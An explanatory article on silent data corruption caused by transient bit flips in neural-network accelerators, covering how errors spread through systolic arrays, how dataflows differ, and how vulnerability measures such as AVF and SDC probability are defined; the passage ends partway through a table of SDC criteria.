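# Silent data corruption from transient hardware faults in neural-network inference, and how vulnerability is measured

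## What is silent data corruption, and how does an accelerator run a neural network?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that a computer delivers without crashing, hanging or signalling an error. One cause is a transient fault, or soft error, in which a temporary disturbance such as a particle strike flips a bit in a chip without damaging the circuit. These faults can occur whenever a neural network runs, but much of the research is on inference, when a trained network processes new inputs. Image classifiers in particular are studied because a changed class label is easy to recognise.

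Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, and flipped one bit per run while it executed image classifiers. In many cases the classifier mislabeled a truck, and nothing in the run reported an error. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car that brakes when the network correctly labels an oncoming truck, but may not brake if a flipped bit changes the label to "bird".

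A classifier can also mistake a truck for a bird on healthy hardware. Researchers therefore compare the faulty run with a golden run, the fault-free execution of the same network on the same image, rather than with the true label. If the golden run outputs "bird" for a truck, a bit flip that changes the output to "truck" counts as a corruption, while one that leaves it as "bird" does not.

The comparison works only if two healthy runs give the same result. They do in a simulator, but they may not on graphics processors (GPUs), because floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, which can vary on parallel hardware. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of faulty GPUs at the technology company ByteDance, had to force every run into a fixed order before they could attribute a difference to faulty hardware.

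### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a system's departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the known or supposed cause of an error. In the truck case, the flipped bit is the fault, the resulting wrong numbers are the error, and "bird" is the failure.

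Whether a wrong value counts as an error or a failure depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A wrong product is a failure if the system being tested is a multiplier, but an error if it is the whole classifier, since the wrong product may never affect the label. Papers on neural networks also use these terms loosely, and "soft error" usually means the bit flip itself, which is a fault in the stricter vocabulary.

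Most of what follows a flip fits under three outcomes:

- **Masking.** The effect disappears before it reaches the output that matters. The register may receive a new value before anything reads the bad one, or the network may multiply the bad number by zero.
- **Silent data corruption.** The run finishes normally and the output is wrong.
- **Crash or hang.** The program stops, or never finishes. Zheng and colleagues list separately the errors that hardware or software detects but cannot repair, which also end the program.

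Whether a bit flip counts as masked depends on which output one compares. A fault can change the last digits of a network's scores without changing the winning class. A bit-by-bit comparison with the golden run, the normal practice for ordinary programs, would record this as a corruption. Li and colleagues call that comparison misleading for a classifier, whose output is a ranked list, and focus on whether the top-ranked class changes (a top-1 class change).

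### Transient faults, defective chips and attacks

A chip keeps its working values in flip-flops and latches, circuits that each hold one bit. The gates between them, called combinational logic, add, multiply and compare but store nothing. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an energetic particle can flip a bit. The particle can hit a flip-flop directly and reverse its bit, or it can deposit charge in a gate and produce a short voltage glitch at the gate's output. The glitch travels through the logic and does harm only if a flip-flop captures it at the clock edge, so many studies leave glitches out. When Tyagi and colleagues included them, the estimated reliability of every block of the chip fell.

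Besides radiation, a brief dip in the supply voltage, called a voltage droop, can cause a fault. It slows the gates, so a flip-flop may store a value before the correct one has arrived. In either case the circuit is undamaged, so the next value written to the flip-flop will be right, and a second run of the same program will almost certainly give the right answer.

Simulations usually flip exactly one bit per run, which describes a particle strike on a register well but simplifies faults in arithmetic circuits. Independent strikes are very unlikely to flip two bits at once. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that the chance of a flip in a given flip-flop during a given clock cycle is around 10⁻¹⁸, so two chosen flip-flops would flip together with a probability of around 10⁻³⁶. But a single fault inside a multiplier can corrupt several bits of the product. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*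 (2026) reports on over three million simulator hours of fault injection into the gates of a production-class GPU. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and some faults instead turned results into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number").

Other faults last longer. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) lists particle strikes, which cause transient faults, alongside increased resistance, which causes intermittent faults, and electromigration, in which current gradually displaces metal atoms in a wire, causing permanent faults. The distinction matters when reading about data centres, where "silent data corruption" often means that a chip is defective. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a method for testing processors, even presents it as a term coined for processor defects and bugs that quietly produce wrong results.

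The best-documented early report came from Facebook, now Meta. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that miscomputed. In their main case, a database was losing files, and engineers traced the loss to core 59 of one processor. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, that core returned 0 every time, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². An error caused by a particle strike would not recur this consistently, and Dixit and colleagues state that the failures are reproducible and not transient.

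Zheng and colleagues found similar results in 23 defective GPUs. Errors depended on the operation and the input values, and the memory error counters gave no warning. Some chips failed on every replay of the workload that had exposed them, while others failed as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the corruptions, and about 40% appeared around a year into service, which suggests ageing.

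Such defects now seem to outnumber soft errors in large fleets. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for soft-error bit flips. It gives no time span for either figure, so the comparison is only rough. Meta uses "transient errors" for a separate category, faults that come and go with load or temperature. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise call corruption from transient faults comparatively rare on Earth, and expect it to matter more if companies put data centres in space.

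Defects and soft errors need different methods of study. A strike can land on any bit at any moment, so a researcher can choose places and times at random and estimate an average. A defective chip repeats its own mistake, so an average over all possible bits is a poor guide to its behaviour. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, the attacker accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Avižienis and colleagues classify malicious faults separately because natural faults have no objective or intent. An attacker looks for the few bits that do the most damage, so attack studies describe a worst case rather than the usual effect of a random flip.

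### From weights to class scores

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers and computes a new set, the activations, which it passes to the next layer. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from image to image during inference.

Running a neural network consists almost entirely of one operation, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum. With weights 2, −1 and 3 and activations 4, 5 and 1, the running sum is 8, then 3, then 6, which is the result.

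In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a kernel slides across the input. Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin (2025), in *FORTALESA*, a design for a fault-tolerant accelerator, write the output at position (u, v) as

$$y_{(u,v)}=\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{(c,i,j)}\cdot x_{(c,\,u+i,\,v+j)}+b$$

where w are the weights, x the input activations, b a constant called the bias, and (i, j) a position within the kernel. The index c runs over the input channels, the parallel grids of numbers that make up the input (for a colour photograph, one each for red, green and blue). A 3×3 kernel over 64 channels needs 576 MACs for a single output value. The same weights serve every position in the image.

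In a fully connected layer, each output depends on every input, with a separate weight for each pair. Classifiers often end with a few of these layers. AlexNet, which appears throughout this literature, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Networks also apply simpler steps between layers. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small area.

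The last layer produces one score per class, 1,000 for the ImageNet collection of photographs and 10 for the smaller CIFAR-10. Many networks then apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into confidences that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score is still ranked first. A fault changes the answer only if it makes another class score higher than the golden run's top class.

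### The processing element and the systolic array

An accelerator does many MACs at once in a grid of processing elements (PEs). Each PE contains a multiplier, an adder and a few registers, which are small groups of flip-flops that each hold one number. On-chip buffers around the grid keep weights and activations near the PEs, and the main memory is outside the chip. Eyeriss, an MIT research accelerator that Li and colleagues used as a case study, had 168 PEs and a 98-kilobyte shared buffer in its original version.

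In a systolic array, each PE passes operands to its neighbours on every clock cycle. Cherezova and colleagues use the output-stationary arrangement, in which each result accumulates in one PE while weights travel down from the top of the array and activations travel right from its left edge. On each cycle, a PE multiplies the weight and activation it has just received and adds the product to its partial sum. Each column computes one output channel, and each row computes one position of the image across all those channels.

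The inputs enter in a staggered pattern so that matching pairs meet in the right PE. The PE in the far corner of an N×N array therefore starts 2(N − 1) cycles after the first. If each output needs M MACs, one batch of outputs takes M + 2N − 2 cycles. For an 8×8 array and the 576 MACs above, that is 590 cycles.

| Part | What it holds | How long | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory and large buffers | All weights and activations, or a large share of them | Many reads | Error-correcting code |
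| Weight register | The weight passing through a PE | One cycle, then on to the PE below | None |
| Input register | The activation passing through a PE | One cycle, then on to the PE on the right | None |
| Output register | The partial sum | Until the sum is complete | None |
| Multiplier and adder | Nothing; they compute | Within a cycle | None |

How far a bit flip spreads depends on which of these parts it hits. A flip in a weight moving down a column can reach more PEs than a flip in a partial sum that stays in one PE.

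### Number formats

The damage from a flip also depends on the bit's role in the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa gives the digits and the exponent gives the scale, as a power of two. If the number is 0.5, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The 16-bit version has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, so its largest values are far smaller.

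Many accelerators for inference use 8-bit integers instead, together with a scale factor that relates them to the original values. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Flipping the lowest bit of 5 gives 4, and flipping the highest gives −123. A single flip changes the integer by at most 128, but it can change a partial sum by much more. Adding up 576 products of 8-bit numbers can take 25 bits, and designers commonly make the output register 32 bits wide, so a flip near its top can change the sum by hundreds of millions before the chip scales the result back to 8 bits.

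Some studies use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a binary point in a fixed position. A 16-bit format might have one sign bit, five bits for the whole part and ten for the fraction.

### Why the registers and arithmetic units get the attention

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few redundant bits beside each word of memory. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the common type can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate that such codes cut the error rate of on-chip memory a thousandfold. But the code protects data only while it is in memory. After a weight leaves the buffer, it passes through registers and multipliers without its redundant bits, and a flip there produces a number that looks as valid as any other. Encoding and checking every register would require extra circuitry in every PE, running on every clock cycle.

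Tyagi and colleagues concentrate on flip-flops and logic because other storage usually has a protective code. Li, Hari and colleagues likewise argue in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 look back at their 2017 study, that latches become the weak spot once all the buffers are protected. The argument depends on that protection. The 2017 study assumed none, and found that some of the buffers in Eyeriss could raise the accelerator's overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

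Faults in control logic, the circuitry that sets the order and timing of operations, can cause crashes or silent corruption. Cherezova and colleagues exclude control logic because, they argue, faults there usually interrupt the program, while faults in registers and arithmetic units corrupt the result silently. Tyagi and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in the Ethos-U55, a commercial accelerator for small devices. Faults in its clock and power block caused crashes and no silent corruption, but the block most vulnerable to silent corruption was also a control unit, the one that steps through the inputs in the right order for the MAC array. A study confined to the array's own registers and multipliers would miss faults in that unit.

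## How does one flipped bit spread through the array?

A wrong number moves through an output-stationary systolic array the same way as a correct one, so the paths of the weights, activations and partial sums determine which results a flipped bit can spoil. Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, a fault simulator for systolic arrays, describe the calculation with equations that combine into one:

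$$s_{i,j}^{(k)}=s_{i,j}^{(k-1)}+x_{i}^{(k)}\cdot w_{j}^{(k)}$$

Here s is the partial sum in the PE at row i and column j, x is the activation, w is the weight, and k counts the products in the sum. Every PE in a row uses the same activations, so x has no column index, and every PE in a column uses the same weights, so w has no row index. Each PE gets its activation from the neighbour on its left and its weight from the neighbour above, one clock cycle after those neighbours used them. A flipped activation therefore reaches every PE further right in its row, and a flipped weight reaches every PE further down in its column. An error in the partial sum affects only that one result, because the sum depends only on the same PE's earlier sum and its new products.

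### From a flipped bit to a wrong output

Cherezova and colleagues give formulas for the size of the damage. Flipping one bit of a signed integer adds an error

$$\varepsilon=\gamma\cdot 2^{\beta}$$

where β is the position of the bit, counted from 0 at the low end, and γ is +1 or −1. For every bit except the sign bit, γ is +1 if the bit changes from 0 to 1 and −1 if it changes from 1 to 0. The sign bit stands for a negative amount (−128 in an 8-bit integer), so the rule reverses there: a change from 0 to 1 gives −1, and a change from 1 to 0 gives +1.

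The PE then multiplies this error by whatever number the flipped value meets. If a flipped weight meets the activation x, or a flipped activation meets the weight w, the errors in the partial sum are

$$e_{\text{weight}}=x\cdot\varepsilon \qquad\qquad e_{\text{activation}}=w\cdot\varepsilon$$

A flip in the partial sum itself, or in the product that leaves the multiplier, changes the sum by 2^β directly, with no multiplication.

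Suppose the PE at row 2, column 3 of a 4×4 array holds the weight 5 (00000101 in binary). Bit 6 flips from 0 to 1, which changes the weight to 69 (01000101), an error ε of +64. If the activation in that PE is 3, the PE adds 207 to its sum instead of 15, so the sum is too high by 192. The next weight to arrive is correct, and so is every later product, but the sum stays 192 too high.

One cycle later the PE passes the 69 down to row 3, which then passes it to row 4. If the activations there are 0 and 10, row 3's result is still correct because it multiplies the bad weight by zero, but row 4's result is off by 640. Row 1 used the weight before the flip, so its result is correct.

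Suppose bit 6 of the activation flips instead, turning 3 into 67. In column 3, the activation is multiplied by the weight 5, which gives an error of 320. It then moves right to column 4, where a weight of −2 would give an error of −128. A flip of bit 6 in the partial sum would change only that sum, by 64. The grid below shows which of the 16 outputs each flip can affect.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
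|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Position 2 | – | – | Weight, activation or partial sum | Activation |
| Position 3 | – | – | Weight | – |
| Position 4 | – | – | Weight | – |

This assumes that a PE multiplies the values stored in its own registers. Some designs multiply the incoming value while storing it, so a flipped weight or activation starts causing errors one PE later.

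A flipped bit in a weight register causes a streak of errors in one output channel, because the rows of the array handle neighbouring positions of the image. Cherezova and colleagues call this pattern a "line". A flip in an activation register produces a "bullet", with errors at the same position in several consecutive channels. A flip in the multiplier or the partial sum produces an error at a single point.

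A real layer has far more outputs than the array has PEs, so the accelerator computes it in tiles the size of the array. A transient flip affects only the tile in progress, whereas a permanently stuck bit would affect every tile. In the 48×48 array that Cherezova and colleagues tested, one flipped weight can corrupt between 1 and 48 outputs, or 24.5 on average if the flip is equally likely in every row.

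Computing the error also requires knowing which weight and activation were in the PE at the time, which can be worked out from the staggered schedule. Counting from zero, the PE in row r and column c starts r + c cycles after the corner PE, so at cycle 35 the PE in row 1, column 2 is on product 32. With a 3×3 kernel, each input channel takes nine products, so product 32 is at position 5 in the fourth channel and uses the weight in the kernel's second row and third column. Cherezova and colleagues calculate the error this way and add it directly to the layer's output, without simulating the array cycle by cycle.

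The formula for the multiplier is a simplification because it assumes that only one bit of the product is wrong. The gate-level study of a production-class GPU found that single-bit patterns were a minority. A real fault in a multiplier may therefore change the sum by an amount that isn't a power of two, but it still affects only one output.

### Reuse: how many results read the same register

Accelerators save energy by fetching a number once and using it many times, so one corrupted number can affect many outputs. In *FIdelity* (2020), He, Balaprakash and Li define the reuse factor of a flip-flop as the largest number of output values that a one-cycle flip in it can corrupt. In the 4×4 array above, the reuse factor is 4 for a weight register in the top row, 1 for a weight register in the bottom row, and 1 for a partial sum anywhere in the array.

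He and colleagues worked out the factor for NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia that has no systolic array. In their configuration, each activation goes to 16 multipliers at once, so a flip in it corrupts one position in 16 consecutive channels. Each weight stays in place for 16 cycles while new activations arrive, so a flip at the start corrupts 16 neighbouring positions in one channel, and a later flip corrupts only the positions not yet computed. These are the same bullet and line patterns as in the systolic array, but here they come from broadcasting an activation or holding a weight in place.

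| Flip-flops in NVDLA | Share of all flip-flops | Outputs a flip can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations on their way to the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | Every output that uses the value |
| Activations between the buffer and the multipliers | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weights between the buffer and the multipliers | 21.6% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sums and finished outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 |
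| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all |

The first row covers few flip-flops, but a flip there puts a wrong number into the buffer, and the chip then uses that number for the rest of the layer. An error-correcting code does not help if the chip computes it after the flip, because the code then protects the wrong number.

He and colleagues checked these predictions against a register-transfer level (RTL) simulation, which models every register of the chip and the logic between them cycle by cycle. Of the 60,000 faults they injected, 10,028 had a visible effect. For all 8,262 of these that began in a data register, the predictions matched the simulation exactly, both in which outputs were wrong and in their values.

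The reuse factor counts wrong outputs but doesn't measure how wrong they are. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline*, flipped bits in each kind of register in an 8-bit systolic array while it ran three small networks. Flips in the 8-bit weight and activation registers rarely changed the predicted class, even though each could affect many outputs. The most vulnerable registers were the 32-bit accumulators at the foot of each column, which add up partial sums. Up to about 25% of flips there changed the class in a three-layer network for handwritten digits, and up to 30% did in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In a similar convolutional network on the digits, only about 2.5% did.

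Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference between registers to the range of values a register can hold and how long it holds data the network still needs. A 32-bit accumulator can hold a far larger error than an 8-bit weight register. It also keeps its sum for a long time, so a strike at a random moment is likely to corrupt a needed value. A reuse factor of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a register is safe.

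### Pulses in the multipliers and adders

A particle strike in a multiplier or adder causes a voltage pulse that lasts a fraction of a nanosecond, and several things can stop the pulse before a flip-flop captures it. If the pulse arrives at one input of an AND gate while the other input is 0, the output stays 0 and the pulse ends there. A narrow pulse can also fade as it passes through a chain of gates. To be captured, a surviving pulse must reach a flip-flop during the short interval around the clock edge when the flip-flop needs a steady input. Pahlevanzadeh and Yu point out in *Systematic Analyses for Latching Probability of Single-Event Transients* that earlier models of capture used only the pulse width and the clock period. Their analysis also includes the gate delays and the length of the interval around the clock edge.

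Vacca, Azimi and Sterpone (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Transient Errors on Systolic Arrays*, traced such pulses through a 3×3 array. They inserted a 250-picosecond pulse at each of 5,819 points in the combinational logic and calculated where it would go. The pulses could reach only 128 of the circuit's 2,377 flip-flops. Across a range of pulse widths, about 3.8% of pulses reached a flip-flop. These pulses had often widened on the way, and those that started at 250 picoseconds averaged 367 picoseconds on arrival.

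A flip-flop captures a pulse only if the pulse is present when the flip-flop samples its input. The array ran at about 75 MHz, so one clock cycle lasted 13.4 nanoseconds, and a 250-picosecond pulse covers less than 2% of that. On a chip running at 1 GHz, the same pulse would cover a quarter of the cycle, so a fast accelerator is much more likely to capture a pulse that reaches a flip-flop.

Once captured in a register, the pulse is an ordinary wrong bit, and how it spreads depends on which register holds it. A pulse inside the multiplier or adder would normally end up in the partial sum and corrupt one output. But Vacca and colleagues found that the most exposed flip-flops were mainly those that receive weights and input data, where a captured pulse can corrupt many outputs.

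Vacca and colleagues then ran four image filters on the array and injected 100 pulses at each of the exposed flip-flops. With three of the filters, about 45% of the pulses led to a wrong output. Some of the other pulses had no effect because the injection forced the signal to 1 when the bit was already 1. With the fourth filter, which sharpens an image, only 25% of pulses caused errors. Its weights alternate with zeros, and a corrupted input adds nothing to the sum when it is multiplied by a zero weight. This advantage disappeared when they laid the same filter out differently across the PEs, so it came from the arrangement of the zeros as well as their number.

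### Control signals

Some flip-flops hold control bits, which determine what the PE does with its data. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) studied two such bits in Gemmini, an open-source systolic array from Berkeley. They ran ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on an 8×8 output-stationary version.

The *valid* bit marks the arrival of new data. If it flips from 1 to 0, the PE skips one multiply-accumulate and the sum lacks one product. In the earlier example, with a weight of 5 and an activation of 3, the sum would be too low by 15, a much smaller error than the 192 from the flipped weight. If the missing product is zero, the sum doesn't change. A flip from 0 to 1 is harder to predict. He and colleagues note that the circuit may then accept a half-finished value as a real result, so they model such faults by replacing the output with a random number.

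The *propagate* bit connects the partial sums in a column. The array sets it to 1 only to load starting values into the PEs or move finished results out, and it must stay at 0 during the calculation. If it flips to 1 too early, the PE overwrites its own partial sum with the one from the PE above. The bit also travels down the column, so every PE below does the same in turn. A flip in the top row of the 8×8 array can therefore spoil eight results, while a flip in the bottom row can spoil only one. Consistent with this, Tonetto and colleagues found the upper rows more critical when they measured how often faults in control bits changed the top-ranked class.

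They saw a similar gradient in the weight registers. Weights in their version move from left to right, and flips in the first columns were the most likely to corrupt the layer's output, because an early flip meets more activations and so is more likely to meet a nonzero one. Most of these errors disappear later in the network. Across the ten networks they tested, an average of 0.55% of injected faults changed the top class, and for ResNet-50 it was 0.34%. A designer who wanted to protect only the upper rows would need to know how the PEs differ, which these averages don't show.

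Both bits belong to what He and colleagues call local control, which affects a few known data registers. Global control flip-flops hold settings for a whole layer, such as its size, its number format or the memory address of its weights. A flip there can corrupt thousands of outputs or make the chip wait for data that never comes.

Cherezova and colleagues leave out control logic because, they say, its faults usually interrupt the program. The NVDLA simulations suggest otherwise. Only 72 of the 60,000 injected faults made the chip time out, all of them in global control. Subtracting the data and local-control cases from He and colleagues' totals leaves about 1,550 global control faults that produced wrong outputs without halting the chip, or more than 20 for every time-out. Only about 9.5% of global control faults left the network's final answer intact. The simulations stopped at the end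 of a layer, so they could not record crashes in the software around the accelerator, and a real system might halt more often. Even so, it seems unsafe to assume that control faults will usually interrupt the program.

### Comparing dataflows

The output-stationary arrangement is one of three common ways to run a systolic array. In a weight-stationary array, the weights stay in the PEs while activations move right and partial sums move down. In an input-stationary array, the activations stay and the weights move. All three follow from the equation at the start of this section. Taheri and colleagues show that which number stays in place depends on which index is spread over time and which is spread over the PEs.

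A flip lasts longer in a value that stays in place, because the array uses that value for longer. *FLARE* (2026) uses this to locate defective PEs: in a weight-stationary array, a wrong weight corrupts every multiply-accumulate in its PE until the tile is done. A particle strike on the weight's register has the same effect from the moment of the strike until the array loads the next weight. The reach of a single transient flip in an N×N array is as follows.

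| Dataflow | Flipped weight | Flipped activation | Flipped partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-stationary | Up to N positions in one channel | One position in up to N channels | One output |
| Weight-stationary | All remaining positions in one channel | One position in up to N channels | One output |
| Input-stationary | Up to N positions in one channel | One position in all remaining channels | One output |

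The number of outputs that one flipped bit can corrupt can depend on the layer's shape as well as the array's dataflow. Suppose an early convolutional layer produces a 32×32 grid in each of 64 channels. A flipped weight in a weight-stationary array could corrupt up to 1,024 positions, and a flipped activation in an input-stationary array could corrupt up to 64 channels. In a late layer with a 4×4 grid and 512 channels, the limits would be 16 positions and 512 channels, so which of these two dataflows spreads an error further can change within one network. In an output-stationary 8×8 array, a flipped bit would corrupt at most eight outputs in either layer.

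Burel, Evans and Anghel (2022) mean this when they write in *MOZART+* that the output-stationary dataflow "inherently limits fault propagation". Cherezova and colleagues cite the work as showing that output-stationary arrays are more fault-tolerant, and chose that dataflow for their own protected design partly for this reason. The main result of *MOZART+*, however, is about the effect of taking a faulty PE out of service. With one faulty PE, the image classifier SqueezeNet lost less than 3% accuracy when the accelerator did this, and 15–33% when it did not. The dataflow was the same in both cases, so these figures do not show how another dataflow would have performed.

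Vacca, Azimi and Sterpone (2024), in *ZOR*, compared only two dataflows, weight-stationary and input-stationary. They tested both on the same 14×14 array on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure), using the same two small classifiers and the same 5,000 faults, with ten images per fault and network. With the input-stationary arrangement, 30% fewer faults caused a misclassification on handwritten digits and 18% fewer on CIFAR-10, but more faults changed the top score without changing the class.

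A faulty column produces the same number of wrong outputs in both arrays, but in different places. In the weight-stationary array it ruins one output channel in every 14 completely, while in the input-stationary array it ruins one position in every 14 across all channels. Vacca and colleagues argue that this matters because the network can treat scattered wrong positions as noise, but a ruined channel removes a whole feature of the image. To test this, they changed the weight-stationary schedule so that each filter moved to a different column for each input channel, which spread the damage from a faulty column thinly over all the outputs. Faults that caused misclassification fell by about 31% and 16%, close to the input-stationary result, with no change to the hardware.

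Those faults were in the FPGA's configuration memory, which defines the circuit, so they persisted through every tile until someone reprogrammed the chip. A particle strike on a data register corrupts at most one tile, and in that case the equality between the two dataflows no longer holds. The output-stationary array is not necessarily less vulnerable to transient flips, because it keeps a wide partial sum in every PE for the whole calculation, and Jonckers and colleagues found that wide, long-lived sums are the most dangerous place for a flip. Its errors reach fewer outputs, but a larger share of strikes may hit a number where a single flip does serious harm.

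## What does a vulnerability percentage measure?

Engineers comparing two designs, such as an output-stationary array and a weight-stationary one, need a measure that combines how often a strike hits a bit the chip still needs with how often the wrong bit then corrupts the answer. The usual measure is the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF), the probability that a fault in a hardware structure causes an error in the program's output. Papers on neural networks also report SDC probabilities, accuracy losses and other percentages, and the same experiment can yield 3% or 28% depending on which of them the researcher calculates.

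### Bits and cycles

Computer architects introduced the AVF in 2003 for ordinary processors. They treated each bit in each clock cycle as a separate place where a fault could strike. A place counts as 1 if a flip there would change the program's output and as 0 if it would not. The AVF is the average over all the places in a structure:

$$\text{AVF}=\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B} t_b}{B\cdot T}$$

Here B is the number of bits in the structure, T is the number of cycles the program runs, and t_b is the number of cycles during which a flip in bit b would change the output.

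Suppose a program runs for 10,000 cycles on a processor with a 32-bit register. For 3,000 cycles the output depends on all 32 bits, and for another 1,000 it depends only on the lowest eight. The rest of the time the register is empty or holds a value that nothing will read again. The output therefore depends on 32 × 3,000 + 8 × 1,000 = 104,000 of the register's 320,000 bit-cycles, so the register's architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is 32.5%.

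AVF varies widely between processor structures. A branch predictor guesses which instructions a processor will need next. A wrong guess slows the processor but never changes a result, so the predictor's AVF is 0%. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction, and its AVF is close to 100%.

The AVF therefore depends on both the circuit and the program, so the same PE can have different AVFs when running AlexNet and ResNet-18. It does not account for how often particles strike, which depends on the manufacturing process and the location.

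Idle hardware lowers the AVF because flips that land in it do no harm. In their paper on *Thales*, a method for estimating a network's accuracy under faults, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) simulated a 32×32 output-stationary array and found that ResNet-18 used only 37% of the array's capacity and a small CIFAR-10 network used 26%.

There are two common ways to estimate an AVF. Analysts can trace which bits the program needs and for how long, and count a bit as needed unless they can show that it is not. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, warn that this method overestimates vulnerability. The alternative is fault injection at randomly chosen bits and cycles. After many runs,

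$$\text{AVF}\approx\frac{\text{number of output errors}}{\text{number of faults injected}}$$

This works only if faults fall evenly on all bits and cycles, including idle ones. The percentage also depends on which failures the researcher counts. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos classify each run as masked, silent data corruption or crash, and their AVF for a processor includes both silent data corruption and crashes. Papers on accelerators often count only wrong answers.

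For a neural network, vulnerability must also be averaged over inputs, because a single bit flip can change the answer for one image and not for another. Cherezova and colleagues ran 10,000 test images for every fault they injected. If a flip changes the class of 300 of them, it counts as 3% in the average, rather than as 0 or 1 under the original definition.

### Which faults are in the denominator

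Li and colleagues report an SDC probability, which they define as the chance of a silent corruption given that the program has used the corrupted value. Faults in idle or dead registers do not enter the calculation at all. The two measures are related by

$$\text{AVF}=P(\text{value read})\times P(\text{SDC}\mid\text{value read})$$

provided that both count the same kinds of error. Since the first factor is at most 1, the SDC probability is never lower than the AVF. They are equal only for hardware that always holds something the program will use. Li and colleagues injected their faults into the values that a software simulator was computing with, so their percentages for the latches in a PE describe an array that is never idle.

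This difference can reverse a conclusion about which layers are vulnerable. Li and colleagues found higher SDC probabilities in the fully connected layers of AlexNet than in its convolutional layers. Cherezova and colleagues left fully connected layers out of their experiments because, they say, the AVF there is very low. Both can be right because a fully connected layer occupies only one row of an output-stationary array. In a 48×48 array, the other 47 rows are idle, so a random flip will probably land in one of them, but a flip in the busy row is dangerous.

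Other measures start the fault at a different level of the system. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos distinguish the first four in this table.

| Measure | Where the fault starts | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) | Any bit of a hardware structure | The program's output or completion is affected |
| Hardware vulnerability factor (HVF) | Any bit of a hardware structure | The fault takes effect in the hardware or reaches the software |
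| Program vulnerability factor (PVF) | A register or memory value that the program is using | The program's output or completion is affected |
| Software vulnerability factor (SVF) | The data of a single instruction | The program's output or completion is affected |
| Parameter vulnerability factor (also PVF) | A parameter of an AI model, such as a weight | The model's output is affected |

The last row comes from *PVF* (2024), which applies the measure to a recommendation model, an image classifier and a text classifier. This parameter vulnerability factor is different from the program vulnerability factor, which has the same abbreviation. A parameter vulnerability factor of 10% for a layer's weights describes the damage to expect once a weight is wrong. It does not include the chance that a particle strike makes the weight wrong.

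The same is true of tools that flip a bit in a weight or activation while the network runs in ordinary software such as PyTorch. Tyagi and colleagues compare the results of these tools to software vulnerability factors. The tools are fast, but they can overestimate or underestimate vulnerability. They inject every fault into live data, which raises the percentage, but they leave out the global control flip-flops, where a flip drastically reduces accuracy. On the networks that Tyagi and colleagues tested, the tools greatly underestimated the loss of accuracy.

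Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tested ten programs on simulated Arm processors and found that multiplying such a figure by the hardware factor doesn't reliably give an AVF. Some faults hit a finished result while it waits in a cache for another device to collect it. They corrupt the output without passing through the program again, so injecting faults into the program can't reproduce them. On average across the programs, they made up 29% of the faults that got past the hardware.

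For 13 of the 45 possible pairs of programs, the order was reversed when they were ordered by the program and software vulnerability factors instead of the AVF. The programs ran on general-purpose processors, and a neural network on an accelerator is far more regular, so the disagreement there may be smaller. But a lower software figure for one network than for another is still weak evidence that it is safer on a particular chip.

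### What counts as a wrong answer

A vulnerability percentage also depends on which faults the numerator counts. Jonckers and colleagues define the fault propagation probability as the share of faults that change the numbers in the network's output but not the class, and the false classification probability as the share that change the class.

Li and colleagues define four kinds of SDC. Cherezova and colleagues use four others from Saca-FI, an earlier fault simulator for systolic arrays. All eight are defined by comparing the faulty run with the golden run.

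| Criterion | The fault counts if |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | The top-ranked class is different |
| SDC-5 | The faulty run's top class is not among the golden run's top five |
| SDC-10% | The top class's confidence changes by more than 10% |
| SDC-20% | The top class's confidence changes by more than 20% |
| Top1-class | The top-ranked class is different |
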